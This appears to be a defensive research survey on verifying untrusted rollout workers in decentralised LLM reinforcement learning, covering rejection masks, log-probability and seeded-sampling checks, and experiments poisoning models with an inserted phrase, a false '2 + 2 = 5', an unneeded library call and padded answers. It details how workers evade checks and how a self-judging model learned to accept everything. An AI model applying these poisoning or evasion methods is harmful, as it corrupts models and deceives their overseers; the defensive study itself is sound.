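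### verl's advice on adversarial samples

verl's documentation is unusual in mentioning hostile data. Li recommends Seq-MIS for severe mismatch or "when the distribution tail is 'toxic' (garbage/adversarial samples)", and Seq-TIS for clean data. The reasoning is that truncation still learns from an extreme rollout at the capped weight, while a mask learns nothing from it.

No experiment in the guides supports this advice. Li writes that verl's presets went through tens of thousands of GPU hours of validation, but describes no run with adversarial rollouts. The mismatch, staleness and Jackpot experiments all used non-adversarial text that the researchers sampled from their own models.

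The advice also depends on which tail the mask covers. Li's mathematical guide describes Seq-MIS as rejecting rollouts whose product is above the limit, meaning the trainer's model gives them a higher probability than the model that wrote them did. Text from another model, reported with truthful probabilities, normally has a very low product, so Seq-TIS already gives it almost no weight. A high product can be a sign that a worker is reporting probabilities that are too low, and a mask is safer than a cap against that. The preset in the usage guide has both a lower limit of 0.5 and an upper limit of 2, and is the better choice apart from its bias against long answers.

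### Newer masks that let rewarded text through

Several later methods apply their mask only in certain combinations of ratio and advantage. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each rollout a budget for divergence. Tokens early in the rollout use it up, which leaves a stricter limit for later ones. But the mask always keeps a token if

A · (r − 1) ≤ 0

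where r is the ratio and A the advantage. A rewarded token with a ratio of 0.0009 meets this condition, so the mask never removes it, however large the divergence. If the ratio has the behaviour policy in its denominator, multiplying by it still shrinks the token.

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) bases its mask on an estimate of the divergence between the two policies, such as the difference between their probabilities, instead of on the ratio. This makes the mask less likely to drop rare tokens, whose ratios can be large even when their probabilities barely change. prime-rl's current loss works in a similar way, with a limit of 0.1 on the difference, and would drop the phrase in the example. If the other model had given each token a probability of only 0.05, the log-ratio could still be −7, but the difference would be too small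 to trigger the mask. Any reduction in the tokens' weight would then have to come from the ratio in the loss.

DeepSeek-V3.2's mask drops a whole rollout if its advantage is negative and the average log-ratio between the sampling policy and the current policy exceeds a limit. The mask therefore keeps foreign rollouts with a positive advantage. In a long failed rollout, averaging would dilute the effect of a short foreign phrase.

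Masking only rollouts with negative advantage makes sense for stale data, where failed rollouts with low ratios seem to cause the collapses. It doesn't protect a network in which someone may want to teach the model a habit, because text has to earn a reward to teach the habit, and these masks let rewarded text through. An operator who adopts one of them should add a rule that applies to both signs of the advantage.

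### A setting to start from

For a trainer with outside workers, the evidence favors token TIS with a cap of 2, plus a rejection rule on the maximum K2 to catch short insertions and another on the mean K3 to catch rollouts that differ throughout. verl accepts several rules at once, so the setting would be `rollout_is: token` with `rollout_rs: "seq_max_k2,seq_mean_k3"`. Limits of 2.5 and 0.01, respectively, are reasonable first values. The trainer should run in decoupled mode, where the loss applies the weights. Nobody has published a test of this exact combination against foreign text.

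The operator should then run the rules on rollouts from a trusted machine, at the lengths and delays that honest workers have, and see how many they reject. If `seq_max_k2` rejects too many long answers from a mixture-of-experts model, `token_k2` can replace it. `token_k2` removes only the outlying tokens, so one routing error no longer discards 10,000 tokens of an honest worker's output, but the text that follows an insertion stays in the loss.

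## Recompute log-probabilities and test the text

Rejection masks compare the trainer's probabilities with those a worker reports, so they are only as reliable as the reports. A validator can avoid relying on the reports by running the worker's assigned checkpoint over the finished text. This gives the probability of every token under that checkpoint, which the validator can use to test whether the checkpoint could plausibly have sampled the text. The PPO and GRPO losses don't include this test, even when the trainer recomputes the anchor policy's probabilities.

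### Why checking costs less than generating

A language model generates text one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. This is called decoding. For every new token, the hardware must load the model's weights and its stored results for the earlier text, which takes longer than the arithmetic. Once the text is finished, the model can process all positions in parallel, which is called prefill.

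Estimates of the saving vary widely. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts prefill throughput at 3 to 5 times that of decoding, while *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 3 to 10 times. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reports that checking in networks of outside workers was 25 times cheaper than repeating the original generation, and Jaghouar and colleagues report that it was up to 100 times faster. These larger figures probably reflect both the advantage of prefill and how slowly scattered machines generate text.

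A validator can reduce its work further by checking only a random sample of rollouts. Rinberg and colleagues stress that no outsider should be able to predict or influence which rollouts are chosen, since a cheat could otherwise behave honestly only on those.

### The checkpoint and the sampling settings have to match

The validator needs the weights that the worker was supposed to use, which are usually older than the trainer's current ones. If training has since lowered a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.02, a token the worker sampled honestly would look ten times less likely under the current weights than it was at sampling time. The validator therefore has to keep each checkpoint for as long as it accepts rollouts from it. In INTELLECT-2, the relay servers kept the last five. Each worker also compared a checksum of its assembled weights with one the trainer published, so that it wouldn't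 be penalized for a corrupted download.

The recomputed probabilities also depend on the sampling settings. Temperature controls how strongly the sampler favours likely tokens. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1, they have probabilities of 0.988 and 0.012 at temperature 0.5. If the worker sampled at temperature 1 and the validator assumed 0.5, the validator's probability for the second token would be about eight times too low. Many samplers also exclude unlikely tokens, either with a top-k setting, which keeps only the k most likely tokens, or a top-p setting, which keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

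A small error in the sampling settings can look worse than using the wrong model. Karvonen and colleagues measured the surprisal of each token, which is minus the natural logarithm of its probability. A token with a probability of 1 has a surprisal of 0, one with a probability of 0.5 has 0.7, and one with a probability of 0.0009 has 7. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average surprisal was 0.50 with the correct settings. It rose to 0.56 when a version of the model compressed to 4 bits per weight wrote the text, and to 0.62 when the right model sampled at temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0.

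Temperature can also hide a real difference between models. Karvonen and colleagues lowered the temperature of a compressed model until its average surprisal matched the original's, and a test based on that average then performed near chance.

### Compare reported and recomputed values

The simplest test checks whether the log-probabilities in the upload match the validator's own. Templar Research includes it among grail-v0's checks. The test needs a tolerance because software differences alone can change a single token's log-probability by as much as 1.0. Since the average difference is much smaller, the validator can set a tight limit on the average and a loose one on individual tokens.

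This test catches workers who misstate their log-probabilities, which protects a trainer that uses the reported values in its ratio or importance weights. But like the importance weights, it doesn't show where the text came from, since a worker can report the right checkpoint's probabilities for text from any source. Once the validator has computed its own values, the trainer may as well use those, but they can correct only for staleness and numerical differences.

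*LOGIC* (Singh, 2025) describes a more elaborate version with the same gap, a test from Inference.net, which runs a decentralised network. Each worker returns the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens at every position, and a verifier recomputes them at ten random positions. The verifier compares the two sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and accepts the worker if the p-value is at least 0.95. Honest workers on two types of GPU had p-values above 0.999. The p-value was about 0.006 for workers who ran a 1-billion-parameter model instead of the 3-billion-parameter one, and about 0.150 for those who ran an 8-bit version of the right model.

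The 0.95 threshold is an empirical cut-off, not a false-alarm rate, and an operator should calibrate it on trusted machines. If the test compared two independent samples from the same distribution, about 95% of p-values would fall below the threshold. Honest workers pass because the verifier recalculates almost the same numbers.

Singh says that LOGIC detects workers who generate with a cheaper model, which holds if they report that model's probabilities. Karvonen and colleagues object that a provider could produce any text and then compute the right model's probabilities on it. The objection seems correct, and the worker's extra pass would take little compute for the same reason that the validator's pass does.

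### Why grail's developers looked beyond hidden-state proofs

INTELLECT-2 and grail-v0 both require proofs based on hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The worker uploads a compact fingerprint of these states, and the validator compares it with its own. INTELLECT-2 used the method from *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025). *TOPLOC* reports that the method detected changed models, prompts and numerical precision with no false positives or negatives, but Karvonen and colleagues found that its single threshold for all models misses small changes such as compression. Their own fingerprint detected a 4-bit model almost perfectly from two tokens.

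Even an accurate fingerprint shows only that the right model processed the text. In grail's early deployment, some workers generated text with a smaller model and used the right one only for the final pass. Others changed the first few tokens of a completion to reveal the answer, which made completions much shorter because the model no longer had to reason it out. Both kinds of rollout could pass the proof, so Templar Research added tests of the token probabilities.

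### Could the model have chosen this token?

If the sampler excludes some tokens, the validator can check whether any of them appear in the text. Blagoev and colleagues let their models sample only from the 50 most likely tokens, so honest nodes ran each incoming completion through their own copy of the model and required every token to be in the top 50. The test works only if all nodes have the same weights, and it stopped some but not all of the poisoning attacks tested.

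The rank test's main weakness is that rank is a poor guide to probability. When the model is almost certain of the next token, the second most likely token may have a probability of one in 10,000 and still pass. The test's advantage is that tokens sampled from the model should rarely fail, because a sampler seldom picks a token ranked near 50th, where a rounding error could push it out of the set.

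A top-p limit is more sensitive to noise because it often falls among fairly likely tokens. In Karvonen and colleagues' vLLM runs with top-k at 50 and top-p at 0.95, between 0.01% and 0.12% of honest tokens were outside the validator's set. At a rate of 0.05%, 39% of honest 1,000-token rollouts would contain at least one such token. A validator should therefore reject a rollout only if it finds several.

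INTELLECT-2 had a separate rule for the end token, which marks the end of a completion. Long completions take more compute to generate, so workers had a reason to stop early. Validators accepted a rollout only if it reached the maximum length or ended with an end token whose probability was above 0.1.

The rule also rejects rollouts that the policy itself ended at an unlikely point. If the policy gave the end token a probability of 0.02 at each of ten paragraph breaks, it would stop at one of them in about 18% of rollouts, and the rule would reject all of those. Rejecting these unusually short rollouts would bias the training sample. An operator can check whether this matters by measuring the end token's probability in trusted rollouts.

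### A second peak, the tenth percentile and the median

Jaghouar and colleagues' validators also inspected the distribution of the probabilities that the large model assigns to the sampled tokens. When the large model wrote the text, most values are close to 1 and the rest tail off towards 0. When a smaller model wrote it, some tokens are ones the large model would almost never choose, so a second peak appears near 0.

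Templar Research's developers tried to capture such changes in a single number. They tested statistics including skewness, kurtosis and a coefficient for two-peaked distributions, but found most of them too noisy or too dependent on the prompt and model. The tenth percentile, below which the least likely tenth of the tokens fall, consistently separated honest rollouts from manipulated ones, as did the median in harder cases. This is some evidence against automating INTELLECT-2's search for a second peak, although it comes from one network.

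The tenth percentile detects a substituted model because that model produces unlikely tokens throughout the text. An edited opening affects far fewer tokens, so grail-v0 applies the test twice, once to the whole rollout and once to its first tokens.

### Four foreign tokens in 1,000

Suppose a rollout has 1,000 tokens with an average surprisal of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.8, which is similar to Karvonen and colleagues' honest runs. The tenth percentile of the probabilities is 0.38, as in their runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Someone then replaces four tokens with foreign ones, each with a surprisal of 7.

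The average rises by 4 × (7 − 0.3) / 1,000, or 0.027. The standard error of the average is 0.8 / √1,000, or 0.025, so the change is about one standard error, well within ordinary variation. This table shows the effect on two statistics, assuming the first 30 tokens are otherwise typical of the rollout.

| Statistic | No foreign tokens | Four in the first 30 | Four in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
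| Average surprisal, all 1,000 tokens | 0.300 | 0.327 | 0.327 |
| Tenth percentile, all 1,000 tokens | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Average surprisal, first 30 tokens | 0.30 | 1.19 | 0.30 |
| Tenth percentile, first 30 tokens | 0.38 | 0.0009 | 0.38 |

The full-length tenth percentile hardly moves because about 100 tokens lie below it, so adding four at the bottom shifts it by only four places. Bringing it down to 0.0009 would take roughly 100 such tokens. In the first 30 tokens, only three lie below the tenth percentile, so four foreign tokens are enough. With three, the result depends on the software. The usual method interpolates between the third- and fourth-lowest values and gives most of the weight to the fourth, which would still be an honest token.

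The length of the opening window therefore determines the shortest insertion the test can detect. Four inserted tokens are 13% of a 30-token window but only 4% of a 100-token window, where they would again hardly move the tenth percentile.

A short window also produces more false alarms. In Karvonen and colleagues' runs of the same model, 1% of honest tokens had a probability below 0.06. If such tokens occurred independently, four or more would appear in the first 30 about once in 4,500 rollouts, or about once per INTELLECT-2 round of 4,096. The true rate is probably higher, because surprising tokens tend to cluster and the opening may be less predictable than the rest.

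The same test could find an insertion in the middle if the validator divided the rollout into windows of 30 tokens. But a rollout of 10,000 tokens has 333 windows, so at the same false-alarm rate per window, about 7% of honest rollouts would trigger a false alarm. The validator would need a stricter limit for long rollouts, and would then miss some weaker insertions.

All these tests depend on the foreign tokens being unlikely. A token with a probability of 0.3 looks ordinary whoever typed it.

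### Set the limits for noise

Differences in hardware and software between honest workers affect the results more in some models than in others. For the two 8-billion-parameter models that Karvonen and colleagues tested, changing the GPU or how the software split the work made almost no difference. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an honest run on Hugging Face's software differed from the vLLM reference about as much as a run that stored intermediate results in 8 bits did. Limits loose enough to include such honest workers will also let through some compressed models, so an operator has to decide whether to accept those workers.

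Karvonen and colleagues suggest a practical way to set the tolerance. The operator makes a small deliberate change on a trusted machine, such as storing intermediate results in 8 bits, and treats any deviation smaller than the one this change causes as noise.

The content of the text also affects surprisal. A count from one to a hundred has much lower surprisal than a list of random numbers, even if the right model writes both. A validator can correct for this by subtracting the model's entropy at each position, which is the expected surprisal of a token sampled from the model.

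Even well-chosen limits will sometimes reject honest text, so Templar Research penalizes some failures more readily than others. A failed hidden-state proof is a hard failure and brings an immediate penalty, because false positives are almost nonexistent. A low tenth percentile is a soft anomaly, which counts against the worker only if it appears in a significant share of the worker's sampled rollouts.

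Suppose an honest rollout fails the percentile test 2% of the time and the validator checks 20 rollouts from each worker. A rule that penalised workers for a single failure would affect 33% of honest workers, while one that required five failures would affect about one in 26,000, if failures were independent. But a worker who edited only one rollout in ten would usually have fewer than five failures too, and so avoid the penalty. An operator can partly address this by dropping every flagged rollout and penalising workers only for repeated failures.

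### Fix the random seed

A sampler chooses tokens using random numbers that the computer generates from a starting value called a seed. If the network assigns the seed, then the seed, model, prompt and settings together determine almost every token. The validator can then check whether the worker submitted the tokens the sampler should have chosen.

vLLM and many other programs use the Gumbel-max method. For each candidate token, the sampler adds a random number g, derived from the seed, to the model's raw score and picks the token with the highest total:

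chosen token = the one with the largest (score + T · g)

T is the temperature. The validator needs only one pass over the worker's text to get the scores at every position, and then repeats the token choices with the same seed. It predicts each token from the worker's preceding text, so one mismatch doesn't affect later predictions.

Token-DiFR, the version by Karvonen and colleagues, measures the gap between the two tokens' totals when the worker's token differs from the validator's. A rounding error can reverse two nearly tied candidates, but the gap is then tiny. A foreign token usually has a much lower total than the validator's token.

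For a token with probability p at temperature 1, the gap follows a bell-shaped distribution centred on log((1 − p)/p), which is about 7 when p is 0.0009. At that probability, each of the four foreign tokens in the example has about a 92% chance of a gap above 4.5. In the tests with 8-billion-parameter models, only about one honest token in 100,000 exceeded that value, not counting tokens that the validator's top-k and top-p filters excluded. The seeded test can therefore find the four foreign tokens anywhere in the rollout.

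It would be less conclusive for Qwen3-30B-A3B with workers and validators on different GPUs. When the workers used A100s and the validator used an H200, about one honest token in 1,000 had a gap above 4.

To detect deviations that affect the whole text, the validator averages the gaps over many tokens. The table gives Karvonen and colleagues' results for Qwen3-30B-A3B as AUC, the chance that a faulty batch of tokens scores as more suspicious than an honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

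| Tokens in the batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit model | 8-bit intermediate results | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

Without a shared seed, a test based on surprisal needs about 5 to 10 times as many samples to detect faults such as compression. It is better at detecting a changed temperature, since a higher temperature directly raises the average surprisal, so both tests are worth running.

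The wrong-seed column is also relevant to selected samples, which tests that use only probabilities cannot detect. A worker who draws eight completions and uploads the best one is using the right model, but at most one of the eight can match the assigned seed. In the wrong-seed runs, 15% to 24% of tokens differed from the validator's choice, compared with about 3% or less in honest vLLM runs. A hundred tokens were enough to distinguish the two almost perfectly.

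For this to work, the worker must not be able to choose the seed. A network could derive the seed from the worker's address and the number of submissions the worker has made, as INTELLECT-2 did to choose questions. A worker who discarded a completion would then get the same seed again within that round. Someone with several addresses could still choose which one to submit from.

Prime Intellect added seeded Gumbel checks to its proofs for SYNTHETIC-2, a run in which more than 1,250 GPUs, from consumer cards to data-centre hardware, generated four million samples. The company reports a false-positive rate of 0.000925%, or 37 penalties. Such checks can therefore tolerate varied hardware, but the workers ran fixed models, and the false-positive rate doesn't measure how many cheats the checks would catch.

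### Add up the evidence from many rollouts

A seeded check still needs a rule for mismatches in honest responses. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, replayed honest responses from four models and found mismatches on 0.40% to 1.75% of tokens. Between 41% and 87% of responses had at least one, so a validator that rejected every response with a mismatch would lose that share of its honest data.

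They were looking for servers that leak secrets through their choice of tokens, but their solution also suits a network that has to judge workers over many rollouts. A validator first measures how often honest responses contain a mismatch with a large gap. It then keeps a score for the server, which starts at 1 and is multiplied after each response by

1 + λ · (A − q)

Here A is 1 if the response contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, q is an upper estimate of how often an honest server's responses contain one, and λ sets how strongly each response changes the score. If q is 0.1 and λ is 5, a response with a mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5, and any other response halves it. For an honest server, the average multiplier is at most 1, so the score doesn't tend to grow. The full method averages the scores for seven gap sizes and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. This keeps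 the chance of a false alarm for an honest server below 1%, however long the monitoring lasts.

In 1,000 resampled sequences per model, the method caught every server that altered tokens without knowing the seed, typically after 6 to 14 responses, and never flagged an honest one. In the same comparison, an older rule that triggered at the first "dangerous" token flagged every honest sequence.

A rollout worker knows its seed because it runs the sampler. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested servers that used the seed to deviate only where two tokens nearly tied. Within 250 responses, their method reliably detected these servers on Qwen3-32B at the two higher rates of deviation, but never on Qwen3-30B-A3B. A worker that deviates only at near ties can't insert an improbable phrase, but it still has some room to select between plausible continuations.

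The guarantee also assumes that the prompts, model and software stay as they were during calibration. Reinforcement learning changes the model at every step, so an operator would have to keep recalibrating on trusted machines. Nobody has published a test of the method during reinforcement learning.

### Make the calculation exactly reproducible

If the same computation always gave the worker and validator identical numbers, any mismatch would prove a deviation and the validator wouldn't need a tolerance. Ordinary software doesn't guarantee this because rounding depends on the order of additions, which can change with the number of requests a server is handling. Karvonen and colleagues point to batch-invariant kernels, low-level routines that keep the order fixed. These kernels give identical results when the model, software and type of device are the same, so a network with varied hardware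 would need a matching validator for each type.

Blagoev and colleagues reach the same conclusion for shared training. They write that with identical models, public seeds and bitwise-reproducible operations, a node could verify another node's completion perfectly, but they did not build such a system.

Even a perfect check compares the text only with the assigned checkpoint. If earlier foreign rollouts raised a phrase's probability from 0.001 to 0.5, its surprisal fell from 6.9 to 0.7 nats, and honest workers sampling with the correct seed will produce it too. The validator therefore has to catch foreign text before the model is trained on it.

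## See how deliberately poisoned rollouts fare

Blagoev and colleagues tested the KL penalty against an inserted phrase as part of a larger set of poisoning experiments. They used shared completions to teach honest models four unwanted behaviours, then tried two defences: a log-probability test and a second model that judged each completion. The work first appeared in 2025 and was published in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026.

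### Four nodes, one of them hostile

The network had no central trainer. Four nodes each held a copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, generated completions, exchanged them and updated their own copies on the pooled text. Each batch had 32 prompts with 12 completions each. One hostile node supplied 96 of the 384 completions, a quarter of the batch. It had the correct answers, so its completions could earn the full reward while the honest nodes' models were still failing.

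Blagoev and colleagues divided the work among nodes in two ways. In the horizontal arrangement, all nodes answer the same prompts, and the hostile node writes three of the 12 completions in every group. In the vertical arrangement, each node chooses its own prompts and writes all the completions for each.

In the mathematics tasks, the reward depended on the final answer and ignored the reasoning before it. In the coding tasks, it depended on the program's output. The hostile node used what the reward left unchecked to teach one of these behaviours:

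- opening the reasoning with a fixed, irrelevant phrase
- writing 2 + 2 = 5 whenever a solution added or multiplied 2 and 2
- calling an unnecessary library, a stand-in for malicious code, in programs that solve mathematics questions
- writing needlessly long but correct answers

The phrase spread to nearly all of the honest models' completions. For the first 15 iterations or so, the models often wrote versions that were a word or two off. The method also worked with a nonsense phrase at the start of every sentence.

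After 20 iterations, the false equation appeared in more than half of the validation completions that combined 2 and 2. Blagoev and colleagues counted only these because the model had no opportunity to make the mistake in the others. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that needed the sum of 2 and 2 but hardly changed on the rest, so a benchmark average could easily have hidden the damage.

The success rate for the library probably understates how much the models learned, because it counted a completion only if the hidden line in the library ran. Some honest models imported the library but never used it, and others called functions it didn't contain. This was also the only attack in which the honest models' reward dropped significantly during training. The drop with the inserted phrase was slight, and an operator watching the reward curve could have missed it.

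Blagoev and colleagues repeated the attacks on 3-billion-parameter models. Success rates still passed 50% after 20 iterations, but most attacks took longer to work. The library attack seems to have done worse than on the smaller model, while the attack on length did much better, perhaps because larger models can sustain longer reasoning. Results from two models this close in size are weak evidence of how the attacks would work on a 32-billion-parameter model like INTELLECT-2.

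### One advantage for every token

GRPO gives every token in a completion the same advantage, so the trainer reinforces an irrelevant opening phrase as strongly as the correct solution that follows it.

Honest models write irrelevant words too, but those words appear in failed completions about as often as in successful ones, so the updates that raise and lower their probability roughly cancel. The hostile node puts its phrase only in successful completions, so the phrase correlates with success in every group, although it contributes nothing to the answer.

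The strength of the effect depends on the poisoned share of the group. Suppose a share p of the completions is poisoned and earns a reward of 1, while all the honest completions fail and earn 0. The group's mean reward is p and its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so each poisoned completion has an advantage of

(1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p) / p)

Multiplying this by the share p gives the total push on whatever the poisoned completions have in common:

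group effect = √(p(1 − p))

| Poisoned completions out of 12 | Advantage of each | Group effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 0.43 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 |

The effect is largest when half of the group is poisoned. With fewer poisoned completions, each one stands out more and gets a larger advantage, which makes up for much of the drop in their number. A single poisoned completion in a group of 12 has 55% of the maximum effect. Limiting each worker to one completion per group, instead of three, therefore reduces the effect by only about a third.

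In variants such as Dr. GRPO, which don't divide by the standard deviation, the group effect is p(1 − p). One poisoned completion in 12 then has 31% of the maximum effect, so limiting each worker's share helps more in these variants.

The push weakens as the honest models improve. With pass-or-fail rewards and three poisoned completions in 12, the group effect is 0.43 when the honest completions all fail, 0.23 when 40% of them succeed and 0.11 when 80% do. Blagoev and colleagues found a similar pattern when they modelled honest rewards as a bell curve. The pattern also fits the slower attacks on the 3-billion-parameter models.

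Poisoned rollouts therefore have the most influence on prompts that the policy can't yet solve. If every honest completion in a group fails, the group would normally provide no learning signal, and trainers like INTELLECT-2's would discard it. A single poisoned completion that earns a reward keeps the group in the batch, and the trainer then reinforces only the hostile node's text in that group.

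In the vertical arrangement, the hostile node writes every completion in a group, so it also controls the baseline. It can also choose its prompts. The false-equation attack depended on that choice because sums of 2 and 2 are rare in the full dataset. An operator can remove both advantages by assigning the prompts and drawing each group from several workers. Neither measure would have stopped the phrase attack, which worked with three poisoned completions in 12 on shared prompts.

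### The experiments never used the clip

Blagoev and colleagues had each node make one update per batch, so every PPO ratio was exactly 1, and they left the clip out of their formula. Their results show how poisoned rollouts affect GRPO when clipping is inactive, not whether clipping works against them.

*Gumbel Substitution* (Fanucci and El Hassani, 2026) describes Reliquary, an open network that trained a 9-billion-parameter model on rollouts from 161 worker accounts. The network took one optimiser step per batch with no KL penalty, and the paper reports that PPO clipping was inactive.

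More updates per batch would have made the clip take effect, but the clip might only have delayed the phrase's spread. If a token's probability can grow by at most a factor of 1.2 per batch, it needs at least 35 batches to go from 0.001 to 0.5, and at least 72 if it starts at one in a million. Blagoev and colleagues report that without any limit, the phrase spread almost completely within 20 rounds. A proper test would start from the same model and the same poisoned rollouts, and vary only the number of updates per batch and the clip range.

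### What the two defences caught

The log-probability test checked whether the model could have sampled every token under its generation settings. The second defence used Llama 3.1 8B as a judge to accept or reject each completion. Blagoev and colleagues report the share of poisoned completions that each defence detected, averaged over 20 iterations.

| Behaviour | Arrangement | Log-probability test | Judge model |
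|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | Horizontal | 100% | 91.7% |
| 2 + 2 = 5 | Vertical | 21.5% | 95.2% |

The other two behaviours were harder to judge. In their summary for Gensyn, the company behind the work, Blagoev and colleagues say they could not get the judge to work on code. According to the abstract of the published version, the two defences between them prevented every attack except the needlessly long answers.

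### A wrong token can be a plausible one

The phrase was easy to detect because a model solving a word problem would almost never open with it. The false equation differs from correct text by one token. After "2 + 2 =", a small model's sampling settings may well allow 5, even if 4 is much more likely. The rest of the solution follows correctly from the wrong number, so the later tokens look normal.

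Detecting a fifth of these completions achieves very little. If half of a group is poisoned and the trainer drops 21.5% of the poisoned completions, the poisoned share falls from 50% to 44%. The group effect falls from 0.500 to 0.496, provided the trainer recomputes the group's statistics. Training on the remaining poisoned completions also makes the model more likely to answer 5 after "2 + 2 =", so later ones are harder to detect.

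A stricter limit on probability would detect more poisoned rollouts but also reject more honest mistakes. A model that writes 5 once in a thousand tries will sometimes do so honestly, so an honest 5 and a planted one can have the same probability. The seeded checks described earlier can tell them apart.

### A selected rollout is almost as likely as an honest one

Needlessly long answers are a different problem, because a worker can get them without changing any tokens. The worker draws many completions from the right model and uploads the longest. Selecting by length, correctness or any other feature leaves very little trace in the probabilities.

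Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact distribution of a completion selected in this way. If the worker keeps the highest-scoring of N samples and no two completions have the same score, the probability of uploading a completion y is

F(y)ᴺ − F⁻(y)ᴺ

Here F(y) is the chance that one sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores lower. The difference between the two is π(y), the policy's own probability of y. Since both are at most 1, the difference between their Nth powers is at most N times as large, which gives

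probability of uploading y ≤ N · π(y)

Under any selection rule, the worker can upload y only if at least one of the N samples was y, and the chance of that is at most N · π(y).

For N = 80, the selected completion is at most 80 times as likely as it would be in honest sampling. The log ratio for the whole completion is therefore at most log 80, or 4.4 nats, which is 0.0044 nats per token over 1,000 tokens. The average log ratio is smaller still, since Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, or 3.4 nats here.

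The total surprisal of honest completions varies by much more than 4.4 nats. If each token's surprisal has a standard deviation of 0.8 nats, as in the earlier example, and the tokens are independent, the total for 1,000 tokens has a standard deviation of about 25 nats. A shift of 4.4 nats would not stand out from that variation even if selection moved the total in one direction, and selecting by length or correctness might not.

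The same reasoning limits every test that looks at one completion at a time, including a judge. Suppose a test rejects a share a of honest completions. A selected completion can fail the test only if at least one of the N samples would have failed it, so the test rejects at most

1 − (1 − a)ᴺ

of the selected completions. With N = 80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, this is 7.7%. At a false-alarm rate of 1% it is 55%, but only a test for the very feature that the worker selected could come close to that figure. A test based on likelihood alone has little chance of doing so, unless the worker selected for unusual likelihood.

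The formula also bounds the harm selection can do. If a is the share of honest completions with some feature, the formula gives the largest share of selected completions that can have it.

| Honest completions with the feature | Most that selection from 80 can produce |
|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.008% |
| 0.1% | 7.7% |
| 1% | 55% |
| 5% | 98% |

A worker who only selects from the policy's samples can't introduce an arbitrary phrase, because the policy would almost never write it. But if the policy already shows a habit 5% of the time, the worker can select for it until it appears in nearly every upload. As the trainer learns from these uploads, the habit becomes more common and the worker needs fewer samples to find it.

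An operator has a better chance of detecting selection by looking at many uploads together. If the policy solves certain prompts 25% of the time, an honest worker would get 15 or more right out of 20 about four times in a million. A worker who uploads the best of eight attempts would get about 18 right. To make this comparison, the operator needs reliable success rates for the same prompts from a trusted machine, and can detect selection only on features they think to measure.

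Assigned seeds deal with the problem more directly, but someone with several addresses could still choose which one to submit from. Fanucci and El Hassani prevent this by making the random numbers independent of the worker, so everyone who gets the same prompt and checkpoint draws the same completions, apart from rounding differences.

Workers can still withhold a whole group after seeing it, which Fanucci and El Hassani say their guarantees don't cover. The loss of pay limits the damage somewhat. A worker who withholds half of its groups isn't paid for them, and can at most double the frequency of any particular kind of group among those it submits.

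### What the judge does to honest answers

A judge looks at meaning, so it can object to a false equation that the policy might plausibly have written. In Blagoev and colleagues' version, the reward is

reward = verifiable reward × judge's decision

where the decision is 1 for an accepted completion and 0 for a rejected one. A rejected completion therefore stays in the group as a failure, and the trainer learns to avoid it.

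This makes the judge more effective than its detection rate suggests. In a group of 12 with three poisoned completions and three correct honest ones, each poisoned completion has an advantage of +1 without a judge. If the judge rejects all three, each has an advantage of −0.58, and the trainer makes the phrase less likely. If the judge accepts one, that completion has an advantage of +1.41 and the two rejected ones have −0.71 each, so their effects on the phrase cancel when the completions are equally long.

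The protection is weaker early in training. If every honest completion fails and one poisoned completion passes the judge, its advantage is +3.32, while the two rejected poisoned completions have only −0.30 each. At a detection rate of 91.7%, at least one of three poisoned completions would pass in 23% of groups, assuming the judge's errors are independent.

The same rule hurts honest workers when the judge is wrong. If eight of 12 completions are honest and correct, each of the eight has an advantage of +0.71. If the judge then rejects two of them, their advantage drops to −1, and training steers the model away from correct solutions. Rejecting a wrong answer has no effect, because its reward was already zero. Blagoev and colleagues report that the judge made learning less efficient, and mistaken rejections are a likely reason, since they instructed the judge to reject a completion for any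 wrong step or irrelevant detail.

The judge performed very poorly when it always chose its most likely next word, but more attacks got through by chance when it could choose from too many words. It also did poorly on some tasks when it gave its verdict without first writing criticisms. Blagoev and colleagues chose a yes-or-no decision over a ranking because early honest completions were mostly gibberish, and a well-written poisoned completion would have ranked above them.

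The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, was more than five times the size of the models in training and already good at the tasks. An operator training a model nearly as capable as the best available may have no such judge. Using the trained model as its own judge failed completely because it ended up accepting everything. GRPO rewarded the models for high-scoring completions but gave no feedback on whether a verdict was right, so the best strategy was to accept every high-scoring completion.

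Blagoev and colleagues also had the models criticise and rewrite incoming completions. The models sometimes removed the poisoned part, but at other times they copied the text unchanged and learned from it. The researchers decided against filtering out completions with unusually high rewards, because a rare success early in training may be what an honest model needs to learn from.

### When the nodes run different models

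In some networks, members can train models of different sizes and designs and share only their completions. To run the log-probability test there, each node would need a copy of every other member's current model, which Blagoev and colleagues consider impractical.

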